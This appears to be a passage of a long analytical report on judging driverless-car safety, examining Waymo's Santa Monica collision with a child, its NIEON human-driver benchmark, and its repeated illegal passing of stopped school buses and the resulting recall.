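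Evidence about one company is even less informative about another, because companies use different sensors, software and operating limits. Jang found 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the form listed no operator of any kind, and 455 of them involved Waymo. A study that selects "driverless" crashes this way is therefore almost entirely about Waymo.

Tesla's fleet had driven only about 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to Electrek. By Waymo's benchmark, average human drivers would have an 88% chance of covering that distance without injuring a pedestrian, so a clean record would be very weak evidence of safety. Cruise published too little mileage data for the IIHS researchers to calculate its crash rate, but 35% of its reported crashes were possibly serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company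 report its mileage by month and location, separating supervised from driverless miles, which would let regulators judge each fleet on its own record.

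## Judging a single crash: the Santa Monica collision and the human benchmark

Investigators can't calculate a crash rate from one collision with a child, but they can still ask whether the car drove as well as it should have. The answer depends on which human driver they compare it with. After the Santa Monica collision of January 2026, Waymo compared its car with an attentive driver who takes over when the child appears. Critics had in mind a driver who would already have slowed down.

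### What happened on 24th Street

The NTSB released a preliminary account on 3 March 2026. At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January, a driverless Waymo car dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were waiting in the southbound lane for the stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, moved to its front, and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the east kerb, and later reported minor injuries.

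The girl came from the car's left, so she had crossed most of its width when it hit her. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her.

The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. This was much better than the response of the Cruise car in 2023, which drove off with a woman underneath it.

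Early accounts differ from the NTSB's in some details. NHTSA's opening document describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV, and Axios' *Robot vs. human* repeats this. But according to the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, the Suburban was waiting in the queue. Other vehicles nearby may well have been double-parked. The difference matters to engineers because a rule that slows the car only for double-parked vehicles would not slow it for an ordinary queue at a stop sign.

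Some writers also accused the car of speeding, but 17 mph was legal where the crash happened. The NTSB places the crash in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph zone. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, by a writer who visited the area, mistakenly gives the limit at the crash site as 15 mph.

Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier. This is possible, but the car had recently turned a corner and may have been accelerating. If it started braking about three metres before the impact, it had nine metres in which to go from 15 mph to 17 mph, which takes a gentle acceleration of only 0.7 m/s². At that rate or higher, it would have left the 15-mph zone within the limit.

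This also makes it hard to judge from the car's speed how cautiously it was driving. Four waiting vehicles take up roughly 25 metres, so the car had not gone far since the junction. The software may have held it to 17 mph because of the queue, or the car may still have been accelerating towards 25 mph. Waymo's logs should show the planner's target speed, which investigators need as much as the car's actual speed.

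Neither federal inquiry has reported a conclusion. In September 2026 the NTSB still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation. NHTSA's inquiry, PE26001, began on 28 January as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and covers an estimated 3,067 cars. NHTSA will examine the car's caution near the school, whether the ADS keeps to posted speed limits, and how Waymo responded after the impact. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters story from 9 November, mentions this inquiry but reports no outcome.

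### How Waymo models an attentive human

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It says a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference would have mattered a great deal to the child.

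The 14 mph figure comes from the NIEON model. NIEON stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", which Waymo (2022) presents as an ideal state of human driving. No real driver is always this attentive, so NIEON is a much harder standard to meet than the average driver. The model works in four steps.

First, the modelled human starts with the speed and position that the Waymo car had when the conflict began, which already reflect anything the car did, or failed to do, to prepare.

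Second, someone has to decide when to start timing the driver's response. Laboratory researchers can start when a light comes on, but as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, real traffic often has no such clear starting point. Waymo's researchers therefore start at the first surprising evidence, an observation that conflicts with what the driver expected. A driver passing a queue of cars expects them to stay put and the road to stay clear, so in a dart-out, timing would start around when the child comes into view.

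Third, the model calculates the response time. An analyst marks the start of the surprising evidence, T₁, and its end, T₂. The response time is then

R = α + β × (T₂ − T₁)

where α and β come from recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. A child who runs straight out makes the danger obvious quickly, so the modelled human responds quickly. If a car drifts slowly across a lane, the response takes longer. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that Waymo can make the modelled human faster by lowering α. The company uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, which makes the comparison stricter.

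Fourth, the modelled human takes evasive action. Braking builds up by 30 m/s² each second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes 0.28 seconds. The simulation tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, then keeps the best result. A real driver has to choose one of these without knowing the outcome. On 24th Street, the queue and the kerb probably left little room to swerve.

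Waymo called the model "peer-reviewed", which was at least partly true at the time. The method for response times had appeared in a journal as *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) adds the evasive action and tests the complete model. Waymo had released a version of this paper in 2022, but SAE scheduled formal publication for April 2026, more than two months after the crash. Peer review of a method also does not check how someone applied it to a particular case. Waymo's post gives the speeds but not the response time, its starting point or the distance, so outsiders cannot check the 14 mph figure.

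### What the published test covered

Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed the crashes, and the researchers put a simulated Waymo car in place of one of the drivers. In 36 potentially avoidable cases, the car had to respond to someone else's surprising action. Its ordinary driving prevented the collision in 20 of these, without an emergency manoeuvre. The researchers applied the NIEON model to the other 16.

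| In the 16 conflicts | Waymo car | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

All six collisions that the modelled human failed to prevent involved a vehicle turning left across another's path. Seven of the 16 conflicts involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on approaches, and both the Waymo car and the modelled human avoided a collision in all seven. The test therefore contains no pedestrian case in which the Waymo car avoided a collision and an attentive human would not have.

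The test also compares Waymo's software with Waymo's model of a human, but does not check that model against real people. Although the response times come from real drivers, the results for these 16 conflicts do not show how quickly an attentive person brakes for a child who runs out from a queue.

Waymo normally uses the model to judge groups of scenarios rather than single crashes. Kusano and colleagues require the car to have no more collisions than the model within each group, and no more events likely to cause serious injury. An event counts as serious when the estimated chance of serious injury reaches 1.5% for child pedestrians or 10% for other pedestrians. Santa Monica would be a tie on the first measure, because the car and the modelled human both hit the child, so Waymo's claim of a safety benefit depends entirely on how hard each hit her.

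Kusano and colleagues see little value in adding many test scenarios in which the modelled human has no chance of avoiding a collision, since these do not separate good responses from bad ones. That is sensible for a test of emergency responses, but only a lower approach speed could help in these scenarios, so a developer needs a separate test for them. The researchers describe their method as one of several that Waymo uses to decide whether a system is ready.

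### Koopman's objection, and the replies

Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that the car should be compared with a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to the risks apparent in the situation. The NIEON model measures the reaction to a child who has already appeared and leaves out whether the car should have been more cautious beforehand. He considers a child coming out between vehicles at school drop-off an ordinary event that a driver should expect. In the Axios article, he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

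Waymo's own research supports much of this. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not account for "managing occlusions" and suggest developing a second reference model for behaviour before a conflict. In their test, the car's ordinary driving prevented more collisions than its emergency manoeuvres did.

One of their cases shows a problem with giving the modelled human the same speed as the car. The real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned across the road. The simulated Waymo car was travelling at the limit, so the modelled human was too. The modelled human could not slow to below the speed at which the real driver had crashed, and the risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the original fatal crash.

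One reply is that Waymo isolates the emergency response on purpose and assesses earlier caution in other ways. Koopman accepts that such models are useful. But Waymo's public statement drew a broader conclusion from the model, calling the lower impact speed a demonstration of "the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver". The model can support a claim about braking, but it can't show that the car drove better than a careful human would have.

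A better reply is that giving the hypothetical human driver the same speed as the car may have favoured the human. The Waymo car was travelling 8 mph below the limit, and many people would have driven faster. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs, who directs an autonomous-vehicle initiative at the University of San Francisco, says Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones while many humans do not. Koopman's contrast with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit" does not fit this car's speed when the child appeared. He wrote before the NTSB released its account, and says in a note that he does not know whether the car had adapted to the situation.

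But Riggs describes typical drivers, while Koopman asks about careful ones. The College Towns writer thought that 20 mph was about the fastest a reasonable driver could go on those streets, and that drivers should creep past the school at drop-off. This is one person's impression from a quiet Saturday. Investigators could get better evidence by measuring how fast people drive past the queue on several school mornings. The slower drivers in that sample would give a rough idea of how fast careful people drive there.

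### How much difference would a lower speed have made?

The reported speeds are enough for a rough calculation. What follows is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash.

Suppose the car began braking 0.3 seconds after the child came into view and then slowed at a constant 8 m/s². At 17 mph, it would have covered 2.3 metres before braking and another 3.2 metres while slowing to 6 mph. The child would therefore have come into view when the car was about 5.4 metres from the point of impact. By the stopping formula used earlier, a car travelling at about 16 mph could have stopped within that distance.

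If the modelled human has the same brakes as the Waymo and hits the child at 14 mph, the human must have started braking after about 0.56 seconds. Waymo's claimed advantage would then come from braking about a quarter of a second sooner. With the same reaction time, a human driving at about 13 mph could have stopped before hitting the child.

| Approach speed | Waymo car's impact speed | Modelled human's impact speed |
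|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human approaching at just under 14 mph would have hit the child at the same speed as the Waymo car did, and a slower one would have done better. On these assumptions, the argument between Waymo and Koopman depends on a difference of about 3 mph in a careful driver's approach speed. The Waymo car did better than a careful driver passing the queue at 17 mph would have, but worse than one passing it at 12 mph, despite its faster response.

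The next table varies the assumptions one at a time. The last column gives the approach speed at which the modelled human would do exactly as well as the Waymo car.

| Assumption | Distance in view | Car could stop from | Human could stop from | Human matches the car at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.4 m | 16.2 mph | 13.1 mph | 13.9 mph |
| Car responds in 0.1 s | 3.9 m | 16.0 mph | 12.4 mph | 13.3 mph |
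| Car responds in 0.5 s | 7.0 m | 16.3 mph | 13.6 mph | 14.3 mph |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 6.5 m | 16.1 mph | 12.9 mph | 13.7 mph |
| Car hit her at 3 mph, not 6 | 5.8 m | 16.8 mph | 13.2 mph | 13.4 mph |

The distance in view varies a good deal with these assumptions, but the speeds hardly change, because a car that hits someone at 6 mph has almost stopped. A slightly lower approach speed would have prevented the collision under any of the assumptions.

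The 14 mph figure for the human is much less stable. If the analyst had started the clock a tenth of a second earlier, the modelled human would have hit the child at about 12 mph, and a tenth of a second later, at 16 mph. Waymo should therefore publish a range of impact speeds and say when it started the clock.

The calculation assumes that a human driver would have seen the child at the same moment the car detected her. A driver's eyes are about two metres behind the front bumper, so a human might have seen her up to a quarter of a second later than a sensor at the front. That delay would strengthen Waymo's argument, unless its model already allows for it.

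It also assumes that the child would have appeared at the same distance from a slower car. A car that had driven more slowly from the junction onward would have been farther back when she ran out, and might have had much more room. If it had set out at a different time, it could also have been closer. A fair comparison would simulate her running out at many different moments for each approach speed.

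Whether and where a car hits her also depends on her own movement. In the illustration, the Waymo car reaches her 0.9 seconds after she comes into view. At 3 metres per second she would cover about 2.7 metres in that time, enough to cross a one-metre gap beside the queue and most of the car's width. This is consistent with where the NTSB placed the impact. The modelled human driver reaches her almost 0.2 seconds sooner and would hit her nearer the middle of the car. A car that slowed a little more than the Waymo did might have missed her without stopping, because she would have run clear of it.

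None of this makes 16 mph a safe speed for passing the queue. If the child had come into view only three metres from the point of impact, the car could have stopped in time only from 11 mph or less, and a planner has to choose the car's speed before that distance is known.

### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

Like Waymo, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping uses a modelled human as a benchmark. It includes two reference drivers that are meant to be competent and careful. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes and tests both.

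The first is the JAMA model, which uses the 0.75-second reaction time mentioned earlier. Before reacting, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, starting when a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the lane's centre. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking.

If this driver had been in the Waymo car's place in the illustration, they would have hit the child at 17 mph before braking, because a car at that speed covers 5.4 metres in 0.7 seconds. The Waymo car therefore compares even better with this driver than with the NIEON model. But to stop in time, the same driver would have had to approach at about 7 mph. People who know they cannot react instantly have a reason to slow down early, and a benchmark that fixes the approach speed removes the main way a careful driver makes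 up for slow reactions.

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, is more anticipatory. It brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s², when a situation is becoming unsafe, and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent. But it still responds only to visible vehicles. Neither model was designed for pedestrians, and Regulation 157 applies both to three situations: another vehicle cutting in, cutting out or braking ahead.

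Olleja and colleagues ran both models on 38 near-crashes recorded in volunteers' cars in the United States. In each one, another vehicle had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed, and let the models respond. The first model generally braked later than the real drivers, and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The researchers conclude that the first model is less competent and careful than it should be, and that the second is too careful.

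The sample somewhat favours the real drivers, because in a near-crash, by definition, the driver avoided a collision. Even so, two models with the same official purpose behaved very differently, so a regulator can't assume that a model represents a careful driver just because a rule describes it that way. Waymo could run a similar test of the NIEON model, using recordings of near-crashes with children.

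### What "careful" adds to "competent"

In *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) interpret "careful" as recognising risk in good time and "competent" as being able to handle a critical situation well. They add that a model can be too careful, which would make a driverless car so conservative that it is of little use. In these terms, the NIEON model tests competence. The Santa Monica car appears to have been very competent, but its carefulness remains unknown until investigators establish what it did about the queue before the child appeared.

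Competence is easier to measure, which is a serious difficulty for Koopman's standard. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), from the newsletter Changing Lanes, is quite sympathetic to holding driverless cars to the standard of professional drivers, but sets out four problems with it.

The first objection is that the judgment relies on hindsight. Two good bus drivers may pass the same school at different speeds, and people usually decide what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong, but a car's software needs a standard set in advance. If every crash counts as proof that the car should have been more careful, no car could ever be cleared. The newsletter replies that in Santa Monica the crossing guard, the children and the double-parked vehicles were obvious beforehand. This answers the objection as to whether the car should have slowed down, but not by how much. The illustration's 16 mph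 figure depends on knowing where the child came out, so it would be unfair to blame the car for missing it by 1 mph. Investigators should instead ask what speed Waymo's software was designed to choose beside a queue outside a school, and why.

The second problem is that explanations given after crashes may become unofficial rules and then grounds for lawsuits, and companies might respond by avoiding every complicated street. The newsletter treats this problem as harder to dismiss and argues that regulators should state plainly that a crash in a complex place does not always imply fault. Koopman, by contrast, thinks Waymo arguably should have avoided school drop-offs until it had dealt with its school-bus violations. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and using a temporary drop-off point a few streets away would have been only a modest inconvenience.

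The third problem is that nobody asks human drivers for a detailed record of what they noticed. The newsletter rightly gives this little weight, since investigators would use such a record if drivers could provide one. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. The car's planned speed, the objects it had detected and the time it first detected the child would be just as useful.

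The last problem with a higher standard is that it could delay driverless cars, and people would drive those miles instead, some of them drunk or distracted. This would be a strong argument if being careful near schools required years of extra development or made the service much slower. But passing 30 metres of waiting cars at 13 mph instead of 17 adds just over a second, and a car that drives cautiously past a school can still replace a drunk driver everywhere else.

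Changing Lanes proposes fixed requirements for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during operating hours, and full disclosure after crashes elsewhere. In the Santa Monica crash, the queue of waiting cars continued past the end of the 15-mph zone, so a rule that applied only inside that zone would have allowed the car to speed up beside vehicles that could still hide a child.

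## Correcting failures after deployment: the stopped school buses

A stopped school bus is a much clearer warning than a queue of cars. Its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side, because children may be about to cross in front of it. Every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for such a bus on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Yet Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin in the 2025–26 school year, and some did so after the company updated its software to prevent it.

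A developer repairing a fault in a deployed fleet has to detect the failure, find its causes, change the software, verify the change, and check whether the failure recurs. Waymo had trouble with several of these steps.

### Detecting the failure

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an inquiry, PE25013, on 17 October in response to a media report of the incident (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred.

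The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to review footage from its buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Drivers had not reported any problem, but the cameras had recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. All 519 of the district's buses have cameras, and a district without them would probably have missed most of these violations.

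Waymo detected part of the problem through its own field monitoring. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions an event on 22 September, found this way, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October, Waymo's engineers were analysing a rise in the rate of such events.

Waymo also received tickets for the violations. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the company must have known about the violations because it paid every ticket on time. Each such ticket is a failure report with a time, a place and a video, so developers should make sure it reaches the safety engineers as well as whoever pays the fines.

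### One symptom, several causes

ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's first explanation, that the car in Atlanta had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. The recall report, filed in December, describes a different fault. Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

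Neither feature was dangerous alone. The rule about blocking buses had worked acceptably until the new prediction method began to trigger it at the wrong time. A developer can catch this kind of fault by running a fixed set of tests that includes scenarios with stopped school buses before all releases, even those unrelated to buses.

The fault described in the recall report cannot have caused every violation. Waymo linked 12 tickets to it, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November, so at least seven must have had another cause. Austin's first violation came a day before the August release, which did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. Atlanta's schools count nine violations, the earliest in May 2025.

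The recall covers cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off, but NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that some cars did not stop at all. Koopman makes the same objection in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He adds that a bus with its stop arm out stays where it is, so a car has no reason to get out of its way.

Engineers can guard against an incomplete diagnosis by sorting the known cases by whether the car never slowed, slowed without stopping, or stopped and then moved off. They can then replay the recorded sensor data through the faulty software and check whether the suspected cause produces each violation. Any violation it does not produce needs another explanation and a separate fix.

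### The November update

On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. The company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, after what the recall report calls "successful validation". The report does not describe the tests.

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent on 20 November, replied that five more violations had occurred since then. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. These five violations are weak evidence against the update, because Waymo had not finished installing it and some cars may still have had the old software.

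Later violations are much stronger evidence. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights on for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Three more violations followed that month. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that in one, on 19 December, a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

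On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided to do so on 2 December and filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 cars, on 10 December. In an ordinary recall, owners take their cars to a garage. Waymo owns its cars and had finished updating them three weeks earlier, so the recall put the fault on the public record but did not change how the cars drove.

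Koopman counts the recall as a second failed repair, but the repair described in the recall report is the November update. Waymo may still have tried another repair in December. According to School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, the company updated its software again a couple of weeks after testing with the district's buses, and violations continued.

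### What a proper check would involve

A short test can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose a car wrongly passes one in every 200 stopped school buses. Even if an update changes nothing, the car has a 61% chance of completing 100 encounters without a mistake. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 600 encounters without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200.

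Waymo has enough data to test new software by replaying recordings of school-bus encounters through it. Its safety chief said in January 2026 that its cars handle thousands of these encounters a week. Replay works better for a stopped bus than for a child who runs into the road, because the bus stays where it is whatever the car does. But engineers cannot rely on the software to find the recordings, because the test would then omit any stopped buses it had failed to recognise. They could find the missed buses by comparing the cars' routes with the school district's bus-stop times and camera records.

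In December, two Waymo cars and seven Austin buses spent four hours together in a parking lot, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. This was a sensible way to record the buses' lights from many angles. A parking lot has no side streets or impatient traffic, though, so engineers also need to build variants of the cases that went wrong:

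| What to vary | A recorded case | Variants to add |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of approach | Side street on the bus's right | From ahead, from behind, from the left |
| Stop arm | Fully extended | Starting to extend, folding back, hidden from view |
| Other traffic | Several cars pass the bus | All the cars wait; a car behind sounds its horn |
| Children | Getting off beside the bus | Crossing, hidden by the bus, none in view |
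| Remote agent's answer | Wrong | Right, late, none |

Engineers also have to check that the correction has not caused a new fault. Waymo's cars used to move out of the way of priority vehicles, and a car that now gives more weight to staying put might block one. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and local officials said the delay did not significantly affect the response. There is no evidence that the school-bus update played any part, but tests of the update should include an ambulance approaching a car that is waiting for a bus.

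### When the human backup is wrong

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an Austin school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and no median. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

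An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

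The ADS had correctly stopped, but the agent's wrong answer led it to commit a violation. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. The agent may have had a poor image or misunderstood the question. Four vehicles had already driven past the bus, which may have made it look inactive. Each of these causes would need a different remedy.

Remote assistance is too slow for a dart-out, but here the car had already stopped and could have waited for the bus to leave. A human backup helps only if the person is reliable on the cases the software refers, which tend to be the ones where the signals are hard to make out. If the software refers 500 active buses a week and the cars always follow the advice, agents who wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time will cause five violations a week that the cars could have avoided by waiting.

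If an agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits a little longer than necessary, but a wrong "No" could send it into a child. The car should therefore accept "Yes" immediately, but act on "No" only with further evidence, such as its own detection of the stop arm folding back. A second agent's opinion would also help, though less if both agents have the same poor picture.

The companies' assurance to Senator Markey's office about dangerous advice is least reliable when a car requests help because it cannot classify what is in front of it. In this case, the software had no firm classification to check the agent's answer against.

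Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that Waymo's most experienced agents belong to a US-based team that mainly deals with events such as collisions, towing and interactions with police. Waymo could reasonably send questions about a bus's lights to the same team, even though they may seem routine by comparison. It could also mix recorded bus scenes into agents' normal work and measure how often they answer wrongly. The recall remedy changed the cars' software, so even a perfect software fix would not have prevented this violation.

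The NTSB was investigating the January incident and others in Austin as HWY26FH007, and later added a violation from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry began in January 2026. A developer needs to correct its procedures before then.

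### Did the update work?

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency had identified "a large number" of reported incidents, most of which happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the update. The query covers 2,895 cars. It could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the update failed. According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

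Both statements can be true. The table combines the violations reported in Austin with Waymo's statement about citations. The numbers of school weeks are approximate.

| Period | School weeks | Known violations in Austin | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 17 November 2025 | 13 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 18 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Mid-January to early November 2026 | 30 | 1 | 0.03 |

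The drop in violations just after the update could easily be chance. At the old rate, six weeks would bring nine violations on average, and there would be about a one-in-five chance of six or fewer. The drop after mid-January is far too large to be chance, but it came two months after the update, so something else probably caused it. Waymo may have changed its software again, retrained its agents or kept its cars away from buses. Knowing which would be useful, because keeping cars away from buses would not make them better at stopping for one.

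Only seven of these 26 violations came after the update, so the majority of incidents that NHTSA places after it must include many that are not in Austin's public count. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post about the full filing, notes that NHTSA lists eight Austin citations and marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. Many of the incidents may therefore come from Waymo's own reports. A lack of citations is reassuring only where buses have cameras and somebody reviews the footage.

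NHTSA's finding that most violations came after the update also doesn't show that the violation rate stayed the same, because the period after the update was longer and the fleet was bigger. Suppose Waymo drove two million miles a week for 12 school weeks before the update and three million a week for 36 school weeks afterwards, or 4.5 times as far. Even if the update had cut violations per mile by three quarters, slightly more than half of all violations would have come after it.

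### Better or worse than people?

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that there had been no collisions in the Austin incidents and that the company was confident its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers".

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the cars were safe around stopped school buses. With 26 violations and no collisions, the chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as 11%. Children were visible in only seven of the first 22 videos, so most of the violations were weak tests of how the cars respond to children. A school bus can also hide a child from a passing car, even if the car's sensors are still able to detect pedestrians, as the recall report states. The law requires traffic to stop so that nobody has to rely on fast braking.

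Critics have tried to compare Waymo's violation rate with that of other vehicles in Austin. In the School Transportation News column, Jim Harris divides about 8,000 illegal passes by the 2.1 million vehicles in the greater Austin area, and 25 Waymo violations by just over 100 cars. He concludes that Waymo had 65 times as many violations per vehicle. Koopman assumes 200 Waymo cars, counts only vehicles in the area the school district serves, and estimates violation rates of about 12% for Waymo's cars and 1% for human drivers.

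These comparisons exaggerate the difference because a robotaxi drives most of the day. By NHTSA's figures for October 2025, each Waymo car covered about 1,000 miles a week, more than four times as much as a private car driven 12,000 miles a year. Per mile, Harris's ratio of 65 falls to about 15, and Koopman's 12 falls to about three. Both still suggest that Waymo was worse than human drivers that autumn, but the guesses behind them are too rough to establish by how much.

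Pickford also notes that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket, while Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped buses. But if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, nearly all ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if the fine had no effect. A fairer criticism is that Waymo can change every car in its fleet with one correction, an advantage human drivers lack, and should have made better use of it.

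The right measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered one. To get a comparable figure for human drivers, somebody would have to review bus-camera footage from the same streets and hours and count both the drivers who stopped and those who did not. Waymo's figures should also be separated by software version and include unticketed violations. If human drivers illegally passed 2% of the stopped buses they met, about 150 consecutive encounters without a violation would be enough to show that a new version does better. With thousands of encounters a week, the fleet would reach that number within a day or so.

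### Limiting service in the meantime

In its November letter, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. When it announced the recall, the company said its software fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Atlanta's schools made a similar request. Since 2017, Texas has banned its cities from regulating driverless cars, so Austin could not impose the limit itself.

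One could reasonably oppose the demand because it would have closed the service for more than eight hours on every school day, and some passengers would instead have travelled with human drivers, who injure more pedestrians per mile. Waymo cited its good overall record with pedestrians in its reply to The Independent, but that record is not evidence of how its vehicles behave around stopped school buses.

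Waymo also had options short of closing the service. Koopman argues that it should have excluded stopped school buses from its ODD until it had proved that the repair worked. The company could have avoided bus routes at the scheduled times, put safety drivers in cars near buses, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading children, whatever its signals. The last option would have prevented the violation of 12 January, with the minor inconvenience that a car would sometimes wait behind an empty parked bus and might have to turn around.

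In November 2026, Waymo did restrict its service while it dealt with a different fault. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the cars off its freeways after encounters with construction zones. The company suspended freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing there with specialists at the wheel, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. Such a restriction protects the public while engineers collect the evidence needed to lift it.

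Such decisions are easier if the developer has defined failure beforehand. The recall covered cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off too soon, and Waymo linked 12 tickets to it. The district counted every illegal pass its cameras caught. NHTSA's information request is broader still and includes passing a bus as the stop arm begins to extend, while children are getting on or off, or as they finish, even if no one issued a ticket.

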